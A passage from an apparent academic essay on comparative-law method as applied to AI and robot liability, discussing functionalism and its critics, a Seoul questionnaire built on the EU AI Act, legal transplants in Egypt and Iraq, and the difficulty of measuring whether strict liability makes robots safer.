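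Giving every country the same problem is the standard method in comparative law. Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz defended it in their textbook, arguing that legal systems face similar problems and tend to reach similar practical results by different routes. Critics such as Günter Frankenberg and Pierre Legrand reply that whoever sets the problem has already chosen the categories. The Seoul questionnaire takes its definition of AI from the EU AI Act and covers fault, causation and defective products. It has no question on whether the harm was direct, which a Hanafi jurist would consider first. A Moroccan lawyer can fill it in easily because Morocco's code also uses French categories. The similarity of the answers therefore partly reflects the questionnaire's own categories.

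Legrand also argued that rules cannot really move between countries, because their meaning does not move with them. Alan Watson had argued in the 1970s that rules routinely move. The custody rule partly supports both views. It reached Egypt and Iraq, but Egypt narrowed it and Iraq weakened it.

Another defect of invented cases is that their facts are already established. In a real claim, the main dispute would be whether the operator took enough care, and an insurer would often settle the claim before it reached a judge. Data on how much victims receive in Paris, Cairo or Beijing, and how long they wait, would be more informative than another reading of article 1242.

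It is even harder to measure whether strict liability makes robots safer. If it halved injuries, from one per fleet each year to one every two years, a researcher would need to observe roughly 47 fleets for a year under each kind of law to detect the difference reliably. The fleets would have to operate on similar streets and have complete accident reports.
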